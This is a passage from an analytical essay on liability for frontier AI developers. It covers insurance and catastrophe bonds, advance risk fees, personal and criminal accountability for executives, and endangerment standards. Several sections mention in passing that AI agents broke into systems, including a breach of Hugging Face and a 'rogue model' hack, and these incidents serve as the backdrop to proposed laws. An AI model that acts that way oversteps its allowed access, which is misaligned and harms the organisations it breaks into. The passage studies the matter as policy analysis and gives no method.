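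A bond also shifts some of the loss from the developer to investors. If investors cover the first $500 million of damages that a company would otherwise have paid, the company has that much less to lose. This matters little to a company worth over $1 trillion, but it means the bond can make a developer more careful only through the coupon. A disaster large enough to trigger the bond would probably lower AI share prices too, so investors who held both would lose on both at the same time.

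AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, it would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. The lack of buyers might equally mean that investors did not know how to judge the danger.

### Exclusions and small policies

Most ordinary business insurance still covers some harm done by AI because insurers wrote the policies before they had considered it. Insurers have been preparing to stop this coverage, and in January 2026 three standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies became available. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). More than 60 insurers had applied to use AI exclusions by September, according to CSIS, and state regulators had reportedly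 approved over 80 per cent of requests.

The insurer W.R. Berkley's version excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business could lose its cover because someone suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. Nobody knows yet how many insurers will use such clauses. AIG said it had no plans to, and a lawyer told Insurance Journal that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for AI than to lose customers. Two leading scholars of insurance law, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that fears about whether AI can be insured would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because insurers were already paying some claims under existing policies and a specialist market would develop.

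A small specialist market offers limits of about $25–50 million per customer. One member, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, covers only businesses whose AI agents meet its safety standard, which outside testers check every three months. Compulsory insurance is supposed to work this way, and the limits are large enough to matter to many of the businesses that build on frontier models. Character.AI's assets sold for a little over $52 million. A $50 million policy would have roughly doubled the money available to its creditors and the families suing it, if it covered their claims.

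Frontier developers can't buy nearly enough insurance for their size. OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers they would own. A captive can set money aside for claims, but it spreads the risk to others only if it buys cover from other insurers.

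Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for a serious AI incident, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It also warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity and expertise to cover a catastrophe, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports.

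Private insurers don't have enough capital to supply cover beyond the assets of the largest developers, which is the cover that would make those developers more careful. The broker Aon estimates that all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had a little over $700 billion of capital in 2025, and they also needed it for hurricanes, earthquakes and plane crashes. A developer worth $1.75 trillion has more than twice that much to lose. Insurers can still help by inspecting developers.

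### Guesswork and the advantage of size

Insurers set premiums for house fires from decades of claims, but they have no similar record for AI. A chatbot's false statement cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion. Neither figure helps much in pricing insurance against a virus or an escaped swarm of AI agents. If an insurer puts the chance of disaster at a tenth of its true value, the premium will be a tenth of what it should be, and so will the amount a developer can save on it by taking precautions.

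CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one American pilots use to report near misses confidentially. It also recommends that governments license independent bodies to check AI systems, and Connecticut will begin a small trial of this in July 2027. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the licensing idea, paid for CSIS's study. These steps would help insurers price common failures and see how careful a company was, but they couldn't show how often AI causes extinction.

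Compulsory cover is also easier for large companies to afford. At the coupons AI Frontiers expects, $1 billion of cover would cost $100–140 million a year. That is less than 1% of the $16.3 billion Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026. Character.AI never earned more than $5.3 million in a month, so the cover would have cost more than its entire annual revenue. Trout would avoid this by exempting models trained with less computing power, which is reasonable as long as smaller models can't do comparable harm.

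If insurers refuse to sell the required cover at any price, the requirement becomes a ban. The United States and its allies used this effect in 2012, when they denied tankers carrying Iranian oil the liability insurance that nearly every major port requires, and Iran's exports plummeted. Some people would welcome a similar ban on the most dangerous AI models, but legislators should decide that openly rather than leave it to insurers, who have no duty to weigh the benefits of AI against its risks.

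### Paying before an extinction

After an extinction, insurers and rivals could not pay, and nobody would be left to compensate. Trout concedes that the same is true of governments. Under both Friedman's scheme and the nuclear fund, companies contribute only after a disaster, so neither would give a developer any additional reason to prevent extinction.

A fee charged in advance partly avoids this limit. The company pays while everyone is still alive, so the fee can discourage it from taking the risk, even though the money will never compensate anyone. In the example, a company worth $1.75 trillion spent $5.6 billion on precautions against an extinction that would cost $82,000 trillion. If it had to pay the expected loss as a fee, it would spend the $113 billion on precautions that society would want. That would reduce the chance of extinction to about one in 8 million and the fee to $10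 billion, which the company could afford.

If precautions don't work that well, the company can't afford the fee, which would exceed its entire value at any risk above about 1 in 47,000. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5 per cent. If a single training run carried even a thousandth of that risk, its fee would be $4.1 trillion. A fee that large would effectively ban the run, even if the benefits to the public were large enough to justify the danger.

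The fee also works only if somebody can tell a safer training run from a more dangerous one. To reward the company for spending $113 billion on precautions, the experts would have to distinguish a risk of one in 8 million from a risk of one in 1,000, and no test of an AI model can do that. If their estimates stayed the same whatever the company did, it would either pay the fee and take no precautions or abandon the project.

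Trout describes his fee as a kind of Pigouvian tax. The developer owes the same amount whether or not the model turns out to be harmless. As with other such taxes, a chief executive can pay it with her investors' money.

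## Personal accountability for executives

Damages and fines, like insurance premiums, come out of a company's funds. They change what the company does only if the people in charge care enough about its money, and company law also protects those people personally.

### How executives avoid paying

If the company paid $1 billion in damages, the founder in the earlier example, who holds $19.7 billion of shares, would lose only about $13 million, and an executive who had sold her shares would lose nothing. Shareholders can sue directors and executives for carelessness but rarely collect much from them personally.

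Many companies' charters include an exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are incorporated, has allowed these clauses since 1986. It extended them to senior officers in 2022, although the company itself can still sue its officers for carelessness. A clause can't excuse disloyalty, bad faith or knowingly breaking the law. In a public benefit corporation, it can normally excuse a director who fails to weigh the public's interests against the shareholders', provided she has no conflict of interest.

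Exculpation doesn't stop outsiders from suing an executive for a wrong she took part in. The company can promise to indemnify her, which means covering her legal costs, damages and sometimes fines. Delaware permits this if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was serving the company. Directors' and officers' insurance covers much of what remains, including claims against her that a bankrupt company can no longer pay.

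After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, shareholders accused the company's directors of neglecting safety. The case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid. *Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, found 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs from their own pockets.

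There is a good reason for these protections. Few sensible people would join a board for a few hundred thousand dollars a year if they could lose their homes over one mistake. But this reason is weaker for a founder who stands to make billions.

### Fines in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Its penalty clause, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), caps fines at $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An amendment cut its maximum fines by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely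 with California* explains.

Both laws apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so the largest fine for a single violation is under 0.2 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue in California and under 0.6 per cent in New York. The share is much smaller for the biggest developers. The table uses Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. It also includes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

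| Maximum fine per violation | Amount | Time Anthropic took to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 16 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 16 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 48 minutes |
| AI Kill Switch Act (not yet law) | $20 million | 5 hours 20 minutes |

California's legislators had considered much larger fines. SB 53 once had a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, tied fines to the cost of the computing power used in training. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the rates as up to 10 per cent for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and $300 million.

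Small fines can have some effect. Fines for multiple violations add up, a proven breach gives victims evidence for their own lawsuits, and bad publicity that took 0.1 per cent off the value of a $1.5 trillion company would cost its shareholders $1.5 billion. But the developer owes the fine no matter who chose to break the rule. The founder in the example would bear about $13,000 of a $1 million fine.

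### Pay that companies can take back

A clawback makes an executive return pay she has already received. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, make a chief executive and finance chief repay a year's bonuses and profits from selling company shares if misconduct led the company to publish inaccurate accounts. The SEC has used this power sparingly. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, although the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the company's fraud.

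A rule that the SEC adopted in 2022 goes further by requiring listed companies to recover any incentive pay that executives received in the previous three years because of errors in the company's accounts, no matter who was at fault. The company may not indemnify them for the loss, which shows that regulators can ban indemnification when they want to. The rule covers Anthropic now that it has listed its shares, but not OpenAI.

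Wells Fargo is a closer precedent for AI because the harm fell on customers. After staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the bank's board cancelled or took back about $69 million in pay awarded to its former chief executive, John Stumpf, and $67 million awarded to Carrie Tolstedt, who had run its branches. The board acted only after a public scandal, and mostly at its own discretion rather than under a legal duty.

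The mandatory clawbacks would not apply if an AI model killed people but the developer's accounts were accurate. They would also miss most of the wealth at stake. OpenAI paid Altman a salary of about $76,000 in 2023, and Anthropic's founders got rich from founding shares rather than bonuses. A useful rule for AI would have to cover the money from share sales. If each Anthropic founder had to leave the $280 million from the listing in an account open to victims' claims for ten years, the founders would also lose that money in a catastrophe that bankrupted the company.

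### Owners who owe more than their shares

Until 1970 the New York Stock Exchange did not let its member firms sell shares to the public, so most Wall Street investment banks were partnerships whose partners were personally liable for the firm's debts. Goldman Sachs remained a partnership until it went public in 1999. When the railway company Penn Central went bankrupt in 1970, investors who had bought more than $80 million of its short-term debt through Goldman were left unpaid. The partners had only about $50 million of capital in the firm, so the lawsuits that followed threatened their own savings.

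In *Better Bankers, Better Banks* (2015), Claire Hill and Richard Painter propose restoring part of that exposure by having a bank's most highly paid people agree to cover some of its fines and unpaid debts from their own wealth, whether or not they were at fault. Each would then have a reason to monitor the others. Large banks have not adopted the idea, but it fits the evidence on New England bankers, who ran safer banks when their households had more to lose.

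Unlimited liability has also failed badly. The shareholders of the City of Glasgow Bank were liable for all its debts, and its collapse in 1878 ruined most of them. The directors had hidden the losses for years, so the shareholders, most of whom were not bankers, didn't know there was a problem to stop. Hill and Painter avoid this by putting the liability on insiders.

Their plan, if applied to Anthropic, would add little to what victims could collect. The founders' $280 million each totals about $2 billion, or 0.2 per cent of the losses in a $1 trillion catastrophe. The plan would matter much more to the founders, who could no longer expect to stay rich after the company failed.

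### A named manager for each duty

Since 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required British banks to assign each important responsibility to a named person. Parliament later extended the regime to most financial firms. Regulators approve each senior manager in advance, and a written statement sets out what that person is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can penalise her, but they must prove that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

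British financial regulators have rarely fined senior bank executives personally. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a move to a new computer system that had locked many customers out of their accounts. Abarca had not done enough to check a supplier's assurances that it was ready. An executive at a frontier AI developer could make a similar mistake by accepting an engineer's assurance that a test environment is secure without checking it enough.

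About 95 per cent of the firms surveyed for a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators involved, said the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, because firms have reason to please their regulator.

The regime covers financial firms that use AI but not the companies that develop it, and it is unclear how it applies even to those firms. In *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, Rundle (2026) complains that recent official findings on good practice with AI do little to clarify what regulators expect. A version for developers could specify who is responsible for approving a training run, containing agents during tests and reporting incidents. If it had been in place before the breach of Hugging Face, an investigator would have known whom to question first.

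### Criminal liability

John Park was president of Acme Markets, an American supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, when inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses. He had told subordinates to deal with it, and they hadn't. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, which carried a $250 fine, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that he meant any harm. Park could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

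Later cases under the same food and drug law brought heavier penalties. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty over the company's false marketing of the painkiller OxyContin. They did not admit that they knew about it, and together they paid $34.5 million. Jack and Peter DeCoster, whose company sold eggs that gave thousands of people salmonella in 2010, were each sentenced to three months in prison. Such prosecutions are rare, though, and mostly involve food, medicines and pollution.

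In *Giorgos Tsetis* (2026), the investor Tsetis describes how this kind of liability affected him when he ran a hair-growth supplement company. He worried about dangers that weren't on the safety checklist and made sure bad news reached him early. He also has money in Anthropic and xAI, so he is arguing for a burden on companies he partly owns. But his evidence is one person's account of his own good behaviour.

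Prosecutors can use the rule in *Park* only where the company has broken a law, and few laws set out what an AI developer must do. The main US hacking statute is a poor substitute because it requires intent. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, who would not consider a charge under the present statute. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju replies that after several break-ins, a company can no longer claim it didn't know its agents might break into systems. That argument is weaker against an individual executive, because prosecutors would also have to show what she herself knew.

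Britain created a crime for reckless bankers after the 2008 crisis. Since 2016, a senior manager has faced up to seven years in prison if she took a decision that caused her bank to fail, knew that it might, and fell far below the standard reasonably expected of someone in her position. Prosecutors had brought no cases under this law by 2025. Few British banks had failed in that time, and it would be hard to prove that one person's decision caused a bank to fail.

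### Proposals for AI executives

In the autumn of 2026 several people demanded that AI executives face prosecution. The economist Baker (2026), in *On the Money*, compared them to drunk drivers and wanted them to risk jail for failing to control a product they know to be dangerous. Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) wrote that anyone else who made a false murder tip and fraudulent visa applications would face arrest, and demanded the same treatment for chief executives "when their products break the law". Pringle reports that Bessent called the Hugging Face breach the "responsibility of the OpenAI management", but Bessent did not propose a law to make management legally responsible.

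The drafted laws focus less on individual executives. The GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee passed unanimously in April 2026, would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with children or encourage them to harm themselves, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Murphy said executives could go to prison under the hacking bill he announced with Hawley, but according to 葉's summary, the bill's terms refer to developers and operators rather than executives.

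| Proposal | Who would face the penalty | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Companies | Bill, through committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers | Bill |
| Hawley–Murphy hacking bill | Developers and operators, and executives according to Murphy | Bill, announced October 2026 |
| Tsetis | Executives who knowingly release a seriously dangerous system or hide problems | Opinion article |
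| Baker | Companies and their managers | Opinion article |
| Sanders | Chief executives | Social media post |

Tsetis comes closest to defining an offence. He would punish leaders who hide problems or who ignore or underfund their safety teams, but he leaves open whether the penalty should be civil or criminal. The AI companies' own promises don't make executives legally accountable. At the White House on 29 September, executives signed a commitment to internal controls and audits. According to Roll Call, Trump called the commitment "morally binding", which means that no court will enforce it.

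### A 5 per cent risk that comes to nothing

Suppose an executive follows accepted industry practice, announces that her new model carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster, and releases it. No disaster occurs. Her company's accounts are accurate and it stays solvent, so she keeps her pay and owes no creditors. She took the steps her peers consider reasonable and broke no law, so she would not be liable under the Senior Managers Regime or the rule in *Park*. The British banking offence applies only if a bank fails, and Hammurabi's code punished a builder only if the house collapsed.

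If 20 executives each independently released a model with a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, there would be a 64 per cent chance of at least one disaster. Most of the 20 would look like good judges of risk. Punishing only those whose models caused a disaster would make the penalty depend on luck, since all 20 made the same choice.

Punishing outcomes also requires enormous penalties. As in the example of the bank, the penalty has to grow as the disaster becomes less likely. If the executive gains G when the release goes well and the probability of disaster is p, it must exceed:

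**G × (1 − p)/p**

If an executive would gain $500 million provided no catastrophe occurs, and the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent, the penalty must exceed $9.5 billion to deter her. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the penalty must exceed about $500 billion, which nobody could pay. A prison sentence can add to the fine, but the length of a person's life limits how much it can add.

A law could instead punish endangerment, meaning the act of exposing others to the risk, whatever happens afterwards. If d is the chance that regulators catch her, the penalty must exceed:

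**G × (1 − p)/d**

If regulators catch every offender, the penalty comes to $475 million at a 5 per cent risk and about $500 million at a 0.1 per cent risk. If they catch half, it doubles. The penalty no longer has to grow as the disaster becomes rarer, so endangerment is a much better basis for punishing anyone who takes a tail risk.

Outside AI, endangering people is already a crime. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still broken the law. British employers must protect the public from risks to health as far as is reasonably practicable, and in 1993 an appeal court upheld the Science Museum's conviction for exposing passers-by to a risk of legionnaires' disease from its cooling system. Prosecutors didn't have to show that anyone had breathed in the bacteria. Under the same law, a director can go to prison for up to two years if the company's offence resulted from her consent or neglect.

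### How much risk is too much

American laws on reckless endangerment generally apply something like a test of whether a person behaved much worse than others in her position. The executive who disclosed a 5 per cent risk has a good defence under that test, because she did what everyone else does. Following common practice is a weaker defence in negligence law. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeal court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

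Somebody outside the industry would therefore have to set the limit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed one for industrial sites in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which considered an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), uses a similar scale of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, but it doesn't specify how probable a material risk is. If the executive's 5 per cent referred to a disaster of that size within a year, it would be 250 times the British limit.

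Any limit on the probability of a disaster has to be lower for larger disasters, as Taleb and Sandis argue. A 5 per cent chance of $1 billion of damage is an expected loss of $50 million, which a useful product could easily justify, but hardly any benefit could justify a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

The harder problem is that nobody can measure the probability of catastrophe. A law that relied on executives' own estimates would punish those who candidly reported a high risk and spare those who privately believed the same but announced 0.01 per cent. Drink-driving laws avoid this by measuring alcohol in the blood, so nobody has to estimate the chance that a particular driver will crash. An AI law could similarly forbid specific conduct, such as testing hacking agents on a network connected to the internet, or releasing a model that has failed a set test of whether it would help with biological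 weapons.

Such rules need an agreed scale of danger, which AI doesn't have. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that without one, courts can't easily tell who is liable. It proposes that government agencies publish hazard levels within six months, modelled on those for nuclear sites and biology laboratories, and that federal examiners be placed inside developers. Senator Maria Cantwell wants the standards agency NIST to write measurable standards for catastrophic risks, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a looser idea under discussion, in which developers would have to show the commerce secretary that they are taking reasonable steps. It would, and probably should,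 be hard for prosecutors to imprison anyone for breaching such a vague duty.

### Objections and replies

A company might shield its leaders by appointing a safety officer who has little power but would take the blame. The TSB case gives this worry some support, since regulators fined the chief information officer but not the chief executive. *Park* suggests holding liable those who had the power to stop the violation. At Anthropic, that would include the founders, who control most of the votes, as well as whoever signs the safety report.

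Executives who fear prison may also hide evidence, or tell their staff never to write down an estimate of risk. The law can respond by punishing concealment more severely than the original mistake. American chief executives already certify their companies' accounts and face up to 20 years in prison for a wilfully false certificate. Congress could require similar certification of safety reports. Whistleblowers would help, but amendments to SB 53 removed its protections for contractors, according to the analysis for the California Legislature. Under *Park*, an executive gains little by staying ignorant, because the Court held that she has a duty to look for violations.

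Personal liability could drive cautious people out of the job. Suppose the penalty for a disaster is ten years in prison. A candidate who puts the risk at 10 per cent faces an expected sentence of one year, while one who puts it at 1 per cent faces about five weeks. The more optimistic candidate is more likely to take the job, even if his estimate is wrong. This is a strong argument against punishing executives for the disaster itself, but penalties for specific conduct have the opposite effect. An executive who always runs the required tests has little to fear from a law against skipping them, however worried she is about AI.

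Responsibility for an AI disaster might be spread over hundreds of engineers, several companies and the models themselves. Johnson reports that at the Senate hearing on the Hugging Face breach, the law professor Paul Ohm said accounts of the incident would read like a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". No employee did those things, however, and a prosecutor might never find one decision that caused them. Under an endangerment law, she would have to prove only that the person responsible for containment had let the tests run without the required safeguards.

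Baker also warns that the government might threaten to prosecute executives for its own ends. He expects Trump's Justice Department to use a major incident to extract a payment from the company involved. The fear is plausible. Pringle reports that shortly after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump mocked him and claimed "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies. Precise offences would leave less room for such abuse than a general duty to be careful. Letting state prosecutors bring cases would keep one administration from deciding alone who escapes prosecution, but it could also expose executives to 50 ambitious attorneys general.

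No court can punish anyone after an extinction, so a penalty for causing one deters nobody. Endangerment laws apply before a disaster, but prosecutions may be too slow. Tolstedt left Wells Fargo in 2016 and was sentenced to three years' probation in 2023. An executive who expects to build superintelligence next year might reasonably ignore a trial that could be seven years away. Regulators can act faster by withdrawing a manager's approval, as British regulators can with bankers. That would remove reckless people before a disaster, which Taleb's filter can't do, but the regulator would also need to be able to stop the work they leave behind.
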